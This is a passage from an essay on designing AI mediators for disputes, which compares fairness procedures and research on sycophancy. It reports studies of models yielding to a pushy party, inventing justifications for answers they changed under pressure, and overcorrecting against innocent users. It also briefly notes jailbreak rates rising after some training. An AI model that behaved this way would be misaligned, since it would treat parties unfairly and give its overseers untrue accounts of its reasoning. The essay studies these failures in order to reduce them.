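Under the simplest rule, each party writes to the mediator privately before reading anything from the other side. Lee then decides what to ask for without having seen Rowan's fury, and Rowan can't gain by always having the last word. The software can also give the drafting model the two statements in both orders and average the results. This is worth doing because the order swayed Suttle and Lillis's judge models.

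The drawback of private statements is that neither party can answer an accusation they haven't read. If Rowan writes that Lee burned the worktop, Lee has to see that claim before it affects the terms. Adri's exchange of summaries is one way to do this, and a single round of replies is another. Private statements also don't restrict what a party writes. If the software collects them through a chat, it should ask questions and give no opinion, because agreeable chatbots left people more certain that they were right in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

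An equal word limit prevents one side from writing more than the other. If each side gets 300 words and Rowan's relatives have to share his allowance, he has much less room for repetition, which strongly swayed models in Schuster and colleagues' experiment. But he can still say six times in 300 words that Lee stained the carpet, and when a model gives way, it often does so at the first assertion.

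The word limit also hurts whoever has more to explain. Rowan can write "Lee stained the carpet" in four words, while Lee may need a hundred to describe a leak, the date Lee reported it and who came to look. So the limit should apply to arguments but not documents, and if one party gets extra space, the other should get the same. The limit also can't make Lee write more. If Lee stops after 60 words, the mediator has to ask Lee questions to fill the gaps, and ask Rowan equivalent ones.

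### Turning each statement into a list

Under a stricter rule, one copy of the model turns each statement into a list of claims, reasons and priorities, and a second copy drafts the terms from the lists without seeing the original statements. Suppose Rowan writes that he has explained this four times, that Lee wrecked the carpet and everyone agrees, that he is furious, that he paid for the cleaning, and that he needs money by Friday.

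| Type | Entry | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Lee stained the carpet | Rowan's word, and he has not said what he saw |
| Claim | Rowan paid £80 for cleaning | Invoice |
| Priority | Rowan needs £600 by Friday | Rowan's word, and the mediator has asked for the bill |

If he explains the same point four times, it becomes one entry on the list. The mediator leaves out his claim that "everyone agrees" unless one of those people can describe what happened. When he is angry, the mediator asks what caused it and adds the answer to the list if it is new. Lee benefits too, because "I was sort of hoping for £550" becomes the same kind of entry as "I demand £800". Most of this protection is lost if the second copy of the AI can also read the original messages.

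The first copy still reads everything, so it could record Rowan's accusation as a fact or leave out a need that Lee mentioned only in passing. Using a separate copy for each party prevents Rowan's messages from influencing Lee's list. Each party should also correct their own list before anyone starts drafting.

Experience with a similar system suggests that corrections need to be easy. *Can You Say This for Me?* (Shen, McMahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a headset system for people who hesitate to speak in a group. The user privately chooses whether to question, challenge, agree or suggest, picks a topic, and selects one of three points written by a model. A virtual character then says it to the group. One participant found this much faster than typing, but another kept refreshing the options, found them too alike, and struggled to express their own ideas. If a mediator offers Lee a menu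 of possible claims, Lee may choose one that was the model's idea. Lee should be able to write entries freely, and the mediator should ask afterwards whether each one is accurate, as the headset system did after each remark.

### Drafting first and logging every change

The mediator can also write a complete draft before either side has reacted to any proposal. Complaints then can't have influenced the first figure, and any later changes are easy to see.

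Hiding the opening demands from the drafter is safer still, because the drafter then can't split the difference between them. The *Comprehensive Arbitration Rules & Procedures* of JAMS, an American arbitration provider, include a similar option for human arbitrators. If both sides agree, the arbitrator decides on an award without having seen their proposed amounts, and the award is then changed to whichever proposal is closest to it.

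A mistake in the first draft may be hard to correct. If Lee forgot to mention a bill, Lee now has to argue against a written figure, which is harder for someone who dislikes arguing. The mediator should therefore ask both sides what the draft has missed before asking whether they accept it. It should also revise the draft in a fresh conversation, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much easier to sway in Suttle and Lillis's experiment when it could see its earlier decision.

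After that, the mediator may change the draft only in response to new information, and it records each change in a log that both parties can read. Suppose the first draft gives each party £500, and neither has yet mentioned the invoice or the electricity bill below.

| From | What arrived | Change to the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Rowan | Invoice showing that he paid £80 for shared cleaning | £40 more to Rowan |
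| Rowan | A third message saying that £800 is fair | None |
| Lee | Bill showing that Lee paid £60 for shared electricity | £30 more to Lee |
| Rowan | Proof that he must pay £600 on Friday | Rowan takes £600 now and pays Lee £90 next month |

Rowan ends up with £510 and Lee with £490. Because the second row shows "None", both can see that Rowan gained nothing by repetition.

A model that gives in could still invent a reason for the log, as models usually did when Hu and Qu asked them to justify answers they had changed under pressure. A reviewer can check an entry by giving a fresh copy of the model only the old draft and the new item, and seeing whether it makes the same change. Parties may also learn to present pressure as information, for example by releasing one small fact a day to keep the terms changing. A shared deadline for evidence limits this, but it hurts people who are slow to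 find their documents.

Showing the log to both sides conflicts with confidential feedback. Rowan may not want Lee to know why he needs the money. The mediator could record "a private need affects timing", in words Rowan approves. That need could change dates or packaging but not the amount, because Lee should not lose money over a reason that Lee can't see and answer.

### Choosing the more reasonable offer

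In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator may award any amount. Gabuthy (2014) describes a long-standing criticism that this freedom leads parties who expect a compromise to exaggerate their claims and avoid concessions. Final-offer arbitration prevents the compromise by having each side name a figure and requiring the arbitrator to pick one. CPR's *Final Offer or Baseball Arbitration* explains that baseball uses it for players' salaries.

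Suppose the arbitrator thinks that Rowan should get £500.

| Rowan asks for | Lee offers Rowan | Splitting the difference gives Rowan | The offer nearer to £500 gives Rowan |
|---|---|---|---|
| £800 | £450 | £625 | £450 |
| £540 | £450 | £495 | £540 |
| £800 | £600 | £700 | £600 |

In the first row, splitting the difference rewards Rowan's ambitious demand, while choosing the nearer offer leaves him £50 short of what the evidence supports. Under the nearer-offer rule, he would do better to ask for £540, as in the second row. Lee could reply by offering £480, and if both knew exactly what the arbitrator thought, they would end up at £500.

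The rule also keeps moderate pressure from changing the outcome when the offers are far apart. If Rowan's anger pushed the arbitrator's own figure from £500 to £570, Lee's £450 would still be nearer to it than Rowan's £800. When the offers are close, though, a small push can decide the outcome. With offers of £540 and £450, moving the arbitrator's figure from £490 to £500 gains Rowan £90.

The rule is a form of arbitration, so it can't simply replace a mediator's proposal. It works only if both parties agree beforehand to accept the result, since Rowan would refuse £450 if he were free to.

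The best evidence on how people respond to these rules comes from pay disputes between New Jersey towns and their police and fire unions. The state used final-offer arbitration by default until 1996 and conventional arbitration afterwards. In *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution*, Kong, Silveira and Tang fitted a model to 586 final-offer cases and used it to simulate 119 later cases under final-offer arbitration. In the simulation, the two sides' offers were 0.92 percentage points apart, compared with the 2.48 points observed.

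However, the moderate offers did not produce better awards. Kong and colleagues estimated the ideal pay rise in each case, and conventional awards missed it by 0.19 points on average, compared with 0.35 for final-offer awards. An arbitrator who has to choose between two poor offers can't correct either. Human arbitrators may also be harder to manipulate than the criticism suggests. In *Arbitrator Decision Making*, Bazerman and Farber found that arbitrators do not simply split the difference, and that they give the offers less weight when the offers are further apart. It is unknown whether a language model does the same.

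### How the timid party loses anyway

In the third row of the table, Lee is so afraid of Rowan's £800 that Lee offers him £600. Lee's offer wins, and Lee gets £100 less than the evidence supports. Farber (1980) showed in *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration* that the rule itself produces this result. The more risk-averse party makes a more modest offer to win more often, and settlements the parties negotiate knowing the rule would otherwise apply favour the other party.

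A worked example shows why. Suppose neither party knows the arbitrator's figure, but both expect it to follow a normal distribution around £500 with a standard deviation of £50. Rowan cares only about his average result. Lee values £*x* at −*e*^(−*ρx*), where a larger *ρ* means more fear of losing. Let *D* be the gap between the two offers, *F* the probability that Lee's offer wins, and *f* the height of the distribution's curve at the midpoint between the offers. If each party is making the best reply to the other,

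*D* = 2(1 − *F*)/*f* for Rowan, and (*e*^(*ρD*) − 1)/*ρ* = 2*F*/*f* for Lee.

If Lee were as indifferent to risk as Rowan, Rowan would ask for £563, Lee would offer £437, and each would win half the time and get £500 on average. If Lee would instead rather have £38 for certain than toss a coin for £100 (a *ρ* of about 0.01), Lee offers £468 and Rowan asks for £566. Lee then wins 63% of the time but gets £496 on average.

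Lee also dislikes the gamble and would settle for £484 to avoid it, while Rowan would settle for his average of £504. So any settlement both would accept gives Rowan between £504 and £516. Rowan's advantage is small here, but it grows if Lee is more frightened or the arbitrator is harder to predict.

The New Jersey unions fit this pattern, as they were more risk-averse than the employers and won 63% of final-offer cases. In Kong and colleagues' simulations, their caution raised the average award from 7.36% to 7.57%. But it also lowered the guaranteed pay rise they would have accepted in place of arbitration to 6.56%, which weakened their position in any talks before arbitration. The effect on average awards is less certain, since Ashenfelter and Bloom found in *Models of Arbitrator Behavior* that final-offer awards in the same state were lower on average than conventional ones.

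Most cases end in the talks before the hearing. According to *Final-Offer Arbitration and Risk Aversion in Bargaining*, more than 80% of the baseball salary negotiations that could go to arbitration settle first, because at least one side dislikes risk. If Lee settles with Rowan to avoid the hearing, no record of awards will show Lee's loss.

### When one side files more and the other stays silent

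The United States uses final-offer arbitration on a large scale to settle disputes over surprise medical bills. A doctor or hospital outside an insurer's network and the insurer each name a price, and a private firm picks one. Hoadley and Watts, in *Spending On IDR Process Pushes No Surprises Act Costs*, report that the government expected about 22,000 disputes a year and that providers started 2.6 million in 2025. Providers won about 85% of disputes that year, with a median award of 445% of the benchmark, the insurer's median in-network rate. Hoadley and Watts found no evidence of a ceiling on what a provider could ask for and still win.

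Providers say the benchmark is too low, which may explain part of this. But the incentives are also poor, because the firms earn a fee for each eligible dispute and the providers, who file the disputes, get first choice of firm. In late 2025, one firm chose the provider's offer in 99.4% of its cases and another in 54.5%, and the first received far more work. An operator that lets Rowan choose between AI mediators after seeing their past results would create the same problem.

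Parties also lose by not responding. The Congressional Research Service's *No Surprises Act (NSA) Independent Dispute Resolution (IDR) Process Data Analysis* attributes most of the providers' improvement in 2024 to insurers that submitted no offer or did not pay the fee. Unlike insurers, Lee has no staff to handle disputes, so if Lee doesn't reply, an AI service should send reminders and then close the case without a result instead of adopting Rowan's figure.

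A simpler protection is to limit the range of possible awards. Under another JAMS option, the parties agree on a minimum and a maximum and need not tell the arbitrator. If Rowan and Lee agreed on £400 and £600, Rowan could gain at most £100 above what the evidence supports, however hard he pressed. But he could also push while they negotiated the limits.

### Sealed bids

In double-blind bidding, each party privately enters the worst deal they would accept. If the two bids overlap, software settles the case at the midpoint, and if they don't, neither side learns the other's bid. No language model has to read the bids, so an angry party can't sway the software, and a mediator that tries to maximize settlements can't aim its proposals at the worst deal one party would accept.

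Suppose each party would accept as little as £350. If both bid honestly, Rowan's lowest figure is £350 and the most Lee would let him have is £650, so they settle at £500. If Rowan bids £600 instead, they settle at £625. But if Lee also bids cautiously and allows him only £550, there is no deal, although both would have accepted any split that gave Rowan between £350 and £650.

People do bid this way. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* reports that bargainers usually misstate their limits, and that earlier researchers who paid bonuses for agreement found the habit too strong to overcome at a reasonable cost in the short term. Sealed bidding therefore stops a party from gaining by being loud but still rewards bluffing, so an honest or anxious Lee will lose to a Rowan who bluffs. It also ignores the evidence, and in the original dispute, where Rowan refuses less than £650 and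 Lee would accept £350, honest bids give Rowan £650.

Allowing several rounds of bidding lets pressure back in, because the more patient party can wait for the other to improve their bid. An operator could limit bidding to two or three rounds and show each party what the evidence supports before they bid.

### A fixed budget of points

In adjusted winner, the method from the earlier divorce example, each party spreads 100 points over the issues. Steven Brams and Alan Taylor described it in the 1990s. NYU's page has a second worked divorce example with five items.

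| Item | Bob's points | Carol's points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement account | 40 | 50 | Carol keeps five sixths |
| Home | 30 | 20 | Bob |
| Summer cottage | 10 | 15 | Carol |
| Investments | 10 | 10 | Bob |
| Other | 10 | 5 | Bob |

Each item first goes to whoever gave it more points, and the tied investments go to Bob because he is behind. That leaves Carol with 65 points and Bob with 50. Of her items, the retirement account has the smallest ratio of her points to Bob's (50/40, against 15/10 for the cottage), so Carol gives up part of it. If Bob gets a fraction *p* of the account, their totals are equal when 50 + 40*p* = 65 − 50*p*, so *p* is one sixth and each has 56.67 points.

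Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues note in *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (2015) that if both parties are honest, neither prefers the other's share and no other division is better for both. But Bob can gain by lying if he knows Carol's points. Suppose he moves nine points from the home to the retirement account, leaving 21 on the home and 49 on the account. He still wins the home, and his fraction of the account rises from 17% to 24%. By their true values, Bob now has 59.7 points and Carol 52.9. The software should therefore collect both sets of points before showing either, and the mediator shouldn't let one party's hints about priorities reach the other.

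The procedure doesn't help if the deposit is the only thing in dispute. Both people would put all 100 points on it, and each would get half even if the evidence supported £700 for Rowan. The procedure suits dividing things that belong to both people, not deciding who owes what. A quiet person may also put few points on something they want but don't expect to get.

Sharing one item can also be awkward in practice. Sun and Talmon propose selling some items and dividing the proceeds. People may well accept such methods, since participants in Schneider and Krämer's experiment in *The Limitations of Fair Division* largely preferred a method closely related to adjusted winner over two alternatives.

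### One draft that both sides criticise

*Getting to Yes* recommends a "one-text procedure". The mediator writes a draft, asks both sides what is wrong with it, and revises it, repeating these steps until it can't improve the draft further. It asks for a yes or no only at the end. Neither party has to announce a concession, and the mediator has no reason to ask Lee "How close can you get?"

The rule suits disputes with many terms, such as how two neighbours will share a drive, but the party who criticises more has more influence on the text. If Rowan sends 12 objections and Lee sends three, and the mediator accepts a third of each, the draft changes four times for Rowan and once for Lee. An operator can allow each side the same number of objections per round and require each objection to name a need that the draft fails to meet. The mediator should also ask both parties what they want to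 keep, so that a party with no objections doesn't have to invent one. Otherwise Rowan's objections may remove a clause that Lee was happy with and never mentioned.

### An AI that speaks for the quieter party

The rules so far restrain the more assertive party, but an operator might instead want the AI to support the less assertive one. In *Amplifying Minority Voices*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) designed a system in which an outnumbered member of a group chat sends views privately to an AI, which rewrites them and posts them as its own. They expected this to make disagreement feel safer.

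*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 96 people in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The researchers gave the seniors and the junior reasons to want different outcomes, and the seniors believed that they could decide whether the junior got a bonus. Each group discussed a promotion and the choice of a contractor, one with AI and one without. The AI either posted only its own counterarguments to the majority or also relayed the junior's private messages without distinguishing them from its own arguments. The juniors rated the experience on seven-point scales.

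| Change in the juniors' ratings, compared with no AI | AI posts only its own counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe to disagree | −0.01 | −1.40 |
| Feeling marginalised | −0.53 | +0.96 |
| Satisfaction with the decision | +1.17 | −0.63 |

Relaying seemed to get juniors to type about 130 more characters, but they sent no more messages. The increase in typing was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. About 80% of the groups' decisions matched what the seniors wanted.

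The interviews suggest an explanation. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors lost nothing when seniors ignored the AI's own argument, but when seniors ignored a message the AI had relayed for a junior, the junior watched their own idea fail and couldn't defend it. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, conclude that protecting a person's anonymity is different from letting them feel heard and credited.

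Shen and colleagues' smaller study had more favorable results for relaying. Half of the 16 participants used the virtual character to make a point they had not said aloud, compared with three who did so on an anonymous text board, though chance could explain the difference. Four of the character's 13 remarks led to related discussion within 20 seconds. One participant used it to test an idea and then joined the discussion in person, but another worried that someone else would get the credit. These groups had no seniors who could withhold a bonus.

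Rowan can't ignore a mediator as easily as the seniors ignored a chat message, because there are only two disputants and the mediator drafts the terms. Lee also can't be anonymous, because any point in Lee's favour obviously comes from Lee or the mediator. It seems better for the mediator to attribute Lee's points openly, in wording Lee has approved, and to let Lee answer Rowan's replies.

The mediator can put the counterarguments to the parties as its own questions. It can ask Rowan how a tribunal would view an £800 claim, and ask Lee about the weakest part of Lee's case. If it challenges only Rowan, it becomes Lee's advocate, and Rowan would be right to object.

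### What the limits do to being heard

Word limits, lists and logs restrict how people express themselves, which could make a fairer process feel less fair. In *Procedural Justice* (1975), John Thibaut and Laurens Walker found that people tend to judge a procedure fairer when they control how their case is presented, even if somebody else decides it. Having a say seems to matter apart from its effect on the result. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set students a work target. Students who could comment before the target was decided rated the procedure fairest, but those who could comment only afterwards still rated it fairer than those who had no say.

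This suggests separating what people may write from what the drafter reads. Rowan can send as many furious pages as he likes to a mediator that acknowledges them and asks what happened, while the drafter gets only the list he has corrected. The mediator has to tell him this at the start, because he will probably feel tricked if he discovers later that his pages never reached the drafter. The list can also help him feel heard by showing that the mediator has understood each of his points.

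People can feel heard and still get an unfair result, though. Students in a study by Lind and colleagues felt better about a decision after commenting on it, even though their comments could not change it, so a mediator could use sympathetic listening to make Lee content with £350. The Albuquerque small-claims results are another reason not to judge a mediator by satisfaction alone.

### Which rules suit which dispute

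The pairings below are a starting point for tests, since they rest on how the rules work and on evidence from other settings.

| Kind of dispute | Rules to try first | Who may still lose |
|---|---|---|
| One sum of money, with good evidence (a deposit with receipts) | Corrected lists, a draft written before the demands are known, and a shared log | Someone who kept no records |
| One sum of money, with little evidence | Agreed minimum and maximum, then sealed bids with few rounds | An honest or anxious bidder facing a bluffer |
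| One sum of money, and both want a binding decision | Final-offer arbitration with a randomly assigned arbitrator | The more risk-averse party, especially in settlements before the hearing |
| Several shared belongings that each person values differently | A fixed budget of points, collected from both before either is shown | Someone whose priorities the other can guess |
| Many terms and a continuing relationship (neighbours, separated parents) | One draft, with equal numbers of objections and a shared log | Someone who objects to little and assumes that the rest is safe |
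| An individual against an experienced organisation | Corrected lists, questions to both sides, and no win by default if one side is silent | The individual, if the organisation chooses the service |

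## Choosing or training a model that holds its position

Procedures can limit how much of Rowan's pressure reaches the model that drafts the terms, but some gets through, if only because one copy of the model has to read his messages, so the choice of model still matters. Developers have several ways to make a model yield less to pressure, but they designed nearly all of them for a single user, usually one whose question has a right answer. Nobody appears to have tested whether these methods also work when two users want opposite things.

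### Training a model to ignore the user's opinion

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, found that models agreed with sums they could tell were wrong if the user did. They reduced sycophancy by further training (fine-tuning) the models on artificial examples, made from public language tasks, in which the user's opinion had no bearing on the truth. The method requires examples with known right answers, so it can't easily be extended to questions like who stained the carpet.

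Consistency training removes that requirement by using the model's own answers. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) had a model answer a plain question, then added a remark such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" and trained the model to give the same answer. A variant trained the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading the question, to stay the same with or without the remark. The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally and did not make the models worse at general-knowledge questions. With the activation variant, the smallest model avoided the user's wrong suggestion 64% of the time, up from 49%.

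This is close to using the "once and calmly" test for training. A developer could record what the mediator proposes when both parties are calm, then train it to propose the same terms when one of them presses their case.

The drawback of this training is that it can only teach the model to repeat its calm behaviour. If a calm mediator gives Rowan £625 because it splits the difference, the training would make it hold to £625 more firmly. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, showed this danger in models they had deliberately made sycophantic, so that they confirmed users' wrong arithmetic. Across 174 runs with seven consistency methods, sycophancy fell in only 25% of runs. One of the seven, the activation variant, raised it by an average of 18.8 percentage points. Africa and Mani explain that their models often gave sycophantic answers even to the plain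 questions, whereas Irpan and colleagues' models usually didn't.

The increase was largest, at 19.8 points, in models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and close to zero in those that had, which is reassuring for buyers of commercial models. But Irpan and colleagues also kept only the training examples their model already handled well, and a developer can't do that for a dispute in which nobody knows what a good proposal would be.

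### Changing the reward or the prompt

Another approach is to change the preference training. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) splits the usual single reward into several parts, each aimed at a different way of giving in. This reduced sycophancy across five base models, even under kinds of pressure absent from training, including a follow-up message expressing doubt and a passing mention of an authority ("My doctor told me X, is she right?"). This is some of the best evidence that resistance to one kind of pressure can carry over to others, though every test had one user rather than two parties in a dispute.

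Operators who buy a finished model can usually change only its instructions, and simply telling it to behave well is unreliable. *SWAY* (2026) reports that a prompt including "Do not be sycophantic" helped some models, made little difference to others and made some worse. Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus responded best, but the prompt did not eliminate their sycophancy. The accuracy-first prompt in Pulipaka and colleagues' experiment did much better, so operators should try several wordings.

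### What firmness costs

Most of these results show how often a model resists a wrong suggestion. A mediator also has to accept a correct one, for example when Lee points out that it has misread the invoice. Hussain and Nielbo measured both in their experiment with scripted AI assistants. They defined resistance as the share of correct answers a model kept when the other assistants all gave the same wrong answer, and receptivity as the share of wrong answers it corrected when the other assistants all gave the correct one.

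They tried five prompts that asked for an immediate answer. The table shows how each changed the two rates on the broad-knowledge test, in percentage points. The last column is calculated from those figures.

| Prompt | Resistance | Receptivity | How often the model must be right at first for the prompt to pay off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 | 71% |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 | 53% |
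| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | 68% |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | 66% |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 | 69% |

Every prompt reduced receptivity more than it increased resistance. Hussain and Nielbo wrote one of them, Anchored Reconsideration, to avoid this. It told the model to decide on the merits and to change its answer only for a reason it could name, but it did no better than the others. When they plotted receptivity against resistance, the five prompts and the version without a prompt fell close to a single downward line, which they call a frontier. A prompt could move a model along this line but not above it.

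The last column assumes that the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. Suppose a prompt adds *a* points of resistance and removes *b* points of receptivity, and that the mediator's first view is right in a share *p* of the points in dispute. Each time it is right someone pushes it the wrong way, and each time it is wrong someone corrects it. The prompt prevents more mistakes than it causes only if

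*p* × *a* > (1 − *p*) × *b*, or *p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*).

For Reflection, that is 15.3 / (7.9 + 15.3), or 66%. A mediator that can only guess who stained the carpet is right about half the time, so all five prompts would do more harm than good there. They might be worth using where the evidence is clear and the mediator is usually right.

### Why reasoning helps less in a dispute

The sixth method asked the model to work through the question step by step before it answered. On the 20 subjects where a model could derive the answer, such as mathematics and the physical sciences, this raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On the 37 subjects that mostly tested memory, it did not reliably change either. On the hard science test, where the models rarely completed a derivation correctly, its effect was similar to that of the prompts, raising resistance by 4.7 points and lowering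 receptivity by 10.0.

A derivation helps because it gives the model something to check the others' claims against. Without such a check, a model mostly accepts those claims. With no special prompt, resistance was 74.9% on the broad-knowledge test and 17.8% on short factual questions, while receptivity was 59.6% and 94.3%, respectively.

Much of a deposit dispute resembles the factual questions, because the mediator can add up the invoice but can't work out by reasoning whether Lee promised to clean the oven. In experiments by Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, the highest reasoning setting also helped much less with personal choices than with puzzles.

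Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking something up would help in the same way as deriving it, though they didn't test this. In a mediation, the mediator could ask for dated photographs, the tenancy agreement or messages from the time. This may protect Lee better than any instruction telling the mediator to stand firm, and it lets Rowan correct the mediator when he is right.

### Training that includes the other person

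Models are usually trained on conversations with one user, but there are exceptions. Shu Yang and colleagues cite a 2022 project that fine-tuned models to find agreement among people with diverse preferences, and ProMediConv's mediator learned from dialogues between two parties. Neither project trained its model to resist the more assertive party.

Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made the closest attempt so far in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*. They think models side with users partly because training ignores the other people the advice affects. In their method, a model reads one person's account of a conflict and lists up to three other people with a stake in it. It then writes ten possible replies, some from those people's points of view. A frozen copy of the model plays each person, including the user, and accepts or vetoes each reply.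 Training favours replies that everyone accepts over those that anyone vetoes.

Part of the evaluation gave models both sides of the same conflict, each told as the user's own story. After training, the model told both people they were not at fault in 26.6% of conflicts, down from 62.9%. But it told both people they were at fault in about as many conflicts, so it gave the two sides opposite verdicts in at most about half of them. On ordinary posts from the same forum, it was more likely than before training to blame users whom the forum had cleared.

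Some trained models began replying as one of the other people in the conflict, even describing that person's hurt feelings as their own, and needed another round of training to stop. A mediator that did this would alarm both parties.

The veto is a bigger problem for mediation. Rowan says he would veto anything below £650, and Lee would accept £350, so a method that rewards whatever nobody vetoes would reward giving Rowan £650 and recreate settlement pressure. To avoid this, the simulated people would have to judge each proposal against the evidence instead of defending their own demands. The model also invents the absent person's views, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge may reflect stereotypes. A mediator can ask both people directly because both are present.

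Training a mediator for neutrality instead might make it avoid taking a position. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried neutrality training on statements in which users said they meant to do something harmful, and the neutral model took a clear position in only 0.6% of its replies, compared with 85.5% for their own method. When a user admitted to cheating on a girlfriend, the neutral model replied that the user's feelings were valid and did not discuss the cheating. A mediator trained this way might sound impartial while leaving Rowan's £800 demand unchallenged.

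### Is yielding one habit or several?

If a model yields to everybody for the same reason, training it to hold its position with one user should also help it do so when it mediates between two. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, partly supports this idea but also gives several reasons to doubt it.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied three small models that answered a question correctly until the user named a wrong answer. They replaced the outputs of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another, one at a time to find which ones caused the change. A small set of heads carried the user's opinion. In the model they report on most fully, 8 of the 10 most important heads were the same when the user described the wrong answer without naming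 it, and when the user raised it only after the model had replied. Switching these heads off removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on ordinary questions.

A bare "Are you sure?" affected the model through a partly different set of heads. Only 4 of the top 10 were the same, and the heads' importance in the two cases was only weakly correlated (0.27, against 0.73 to 0.86 for the other variations). Some of the heads seemed to suppress the model's original answer instead of promoting the user's. Rowan proposes an answer when he says "I should get £650" but only rejects one when he says "that's not good enough", so training on stated opinions may do little about his complaints.

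*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied a model that was made to agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, in 948 situations. A classifier reading the replies could tell the three kinds of agreement apart only modestly better than chance, but the model's internal activations separated them perfectly. This is partly to be expected, since the researchers had given the model a different personality for each kind, but the separation was still 96.7% accurate when only the situation varied.

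Their results also support the opposite view. All three kinds shared one dominant direction in the model's activations and largely the same attention heads. Adding the directions they found to a neutral model reproduced most of the approval-seeking and warm behaviour, but removing them from a sycophantic model changed little. So even if there is a common habit, a developer may not be able to remove it by editing one part of the model.

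In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found that they could change sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and flattery independently of one another. In principle, then, a developer could train a mediator to stop conceding to Rowan without making it cold or unwilling to agree with him when he is right.

Behavioural evidence is also mixed. *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) found that models that gave way more to an expert's rebuke also tended to give way more to emotional pressure (correlation 0.74). Yielding to mimicry was less correlated with the other kinds of yielding, and sometimes negatively correlated. A correlation across models doesn't show that fixing one weakness would fix the other.

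In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a model against one problem and measured the effect on others. Training it only against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into doing something it would normally refuse, cut its sycophancy score from 1.00 to 0.42. Training it to stay composed while a user repeatedly rejected its answers left that score at 0.94 and raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 49% to 87%. These figures come from a single model. Gautam and colleagues conclude that training against one problem also helps with another when both need the same correction, but can backfire when they need opposite ones.

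### Whether two users need the same correction

When a single user asks a factual question, the model should ignore the user's opinion because it has no bearing on the answer. A mediator has to consider the parties' demands, limits and needs, and should ignore only how often and how angrily they state them. Irpan and colleagues warn that their training might lead models to ignore too much, and a mediator that had learned to disregard everything a user wants would be useless.

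Training with one user at a time also leaves open which user the model should resist when both parties are users. The mediator might discount their claims equally, which would be harmless. It might instead discount the claims of whichever party sounds more like the users in its training. Those users were pushy, so that party would probably be Rowan, and he could end up with less than the evidence supports because of his manner.

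Some models already seem to overcorrect. In the bet experiment, Claude and Mistral often denied users a bet they had won, apparently to be fair to the absent friend. The extra blame that models placed on innocent users in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' study looks similar. With Rowan and Lee both present, it's hard to say whom an overcorrecting model would favour.

Some carry-over seems likely in the simplest case, where a party states what the answer should be and the mediator has evidence against it. It is less likely for complaints and for questions whose answers can't be checked.

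### Rules in the prompt and filters outside the model

Instead of training a model, an operator can state the rules in the prompt or filter out some requests before the model sees them. Shu Yang and colleagues tried both on the Muses-Bench task in which office workers gave conflicting instructions. The rules were the verified list of roles and authority described earlier, and the filter kept only the requests from whoever had the most authority. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

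| Model | Rules in the prompt | Filter outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −5.8 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.2 | +3.4 (could be chance) | Not reported |
| GPT-4o-mini | −4.0 (could be chance) | +15.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | +7.3 | −5.2 (could be chance) |

Neither method worked for every model. Shu Yang and colleagues suggest that the filter simplifies the choice but can remove context the model needs. They describe it as a way to diagnose the problem, not a system to deploy, because the filter relies on knowing in advance whose requests count.

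Qwen3-30B gained 11 points when it dealt with one top-ranked person at a time, but the gain disappeared when the filter passed on the requests of all the top-ranked people together. This may mean the model has particular trouble with several people of equal standing, as in a mediation.

An operator can't filter out the lower-ranked party when neither Rowan nor Lee outranks the other. The filter would instead have to remove pressure and keep information, as the corrected lists in the previous section do. The uneven results are a reason to test those lists with the model that will receive them.

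### What to decide, and in what order

A buyer or developer can work through the choices roughly as follows.

1. Decide what the mediator will be able to check. Asking both parties for documents, and letting the model do calculations with them, may improve resistance and receptivity together.
2. Compare several models on the service's own kind of dispute, using the matched-pressure test and the mirror test, with reasoning on and off. Scores on general benchmarks are a poor substitute. Yi-1.5-34B-Chat gave up only 1.8% of its right answers in Hussain and Nielbo's broad-knowledge test, but 63.0% on the short factual questions.
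3. Add procedures such as corrected lists and a log of changes, then test again.
4. Try different prompts if the mediator still moves under pressure. Keep a prompt only if the mediator still responds properly to new evidence from either side.
5. Consider training last. Many buyers can't change the model's weights anyway, and training can introduce faults that weren't there before, so a developer has to repeat all the tests afterwards.

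Someone buying a finished service can ask the seller for the model's average shift under pressure and its response to new evidence, each measured for both parties. A seller who offers only a low sycophancy score has probably tested the model with one user at a time.

### An experiment to settle the question

To find out whether one-user training helps in a two-party dispute, researchers could make four copies of one open-weight model. They would leave the first unchanged and give the second the usual consistency training on one-user questions. The third would train on its own answers to the same questions without any added opinions, because Africa and Mani found that self-training alone can change a model's behaviour. The fourth would train on disputes, learning to make the same proposal when one party presses as when both are calm.

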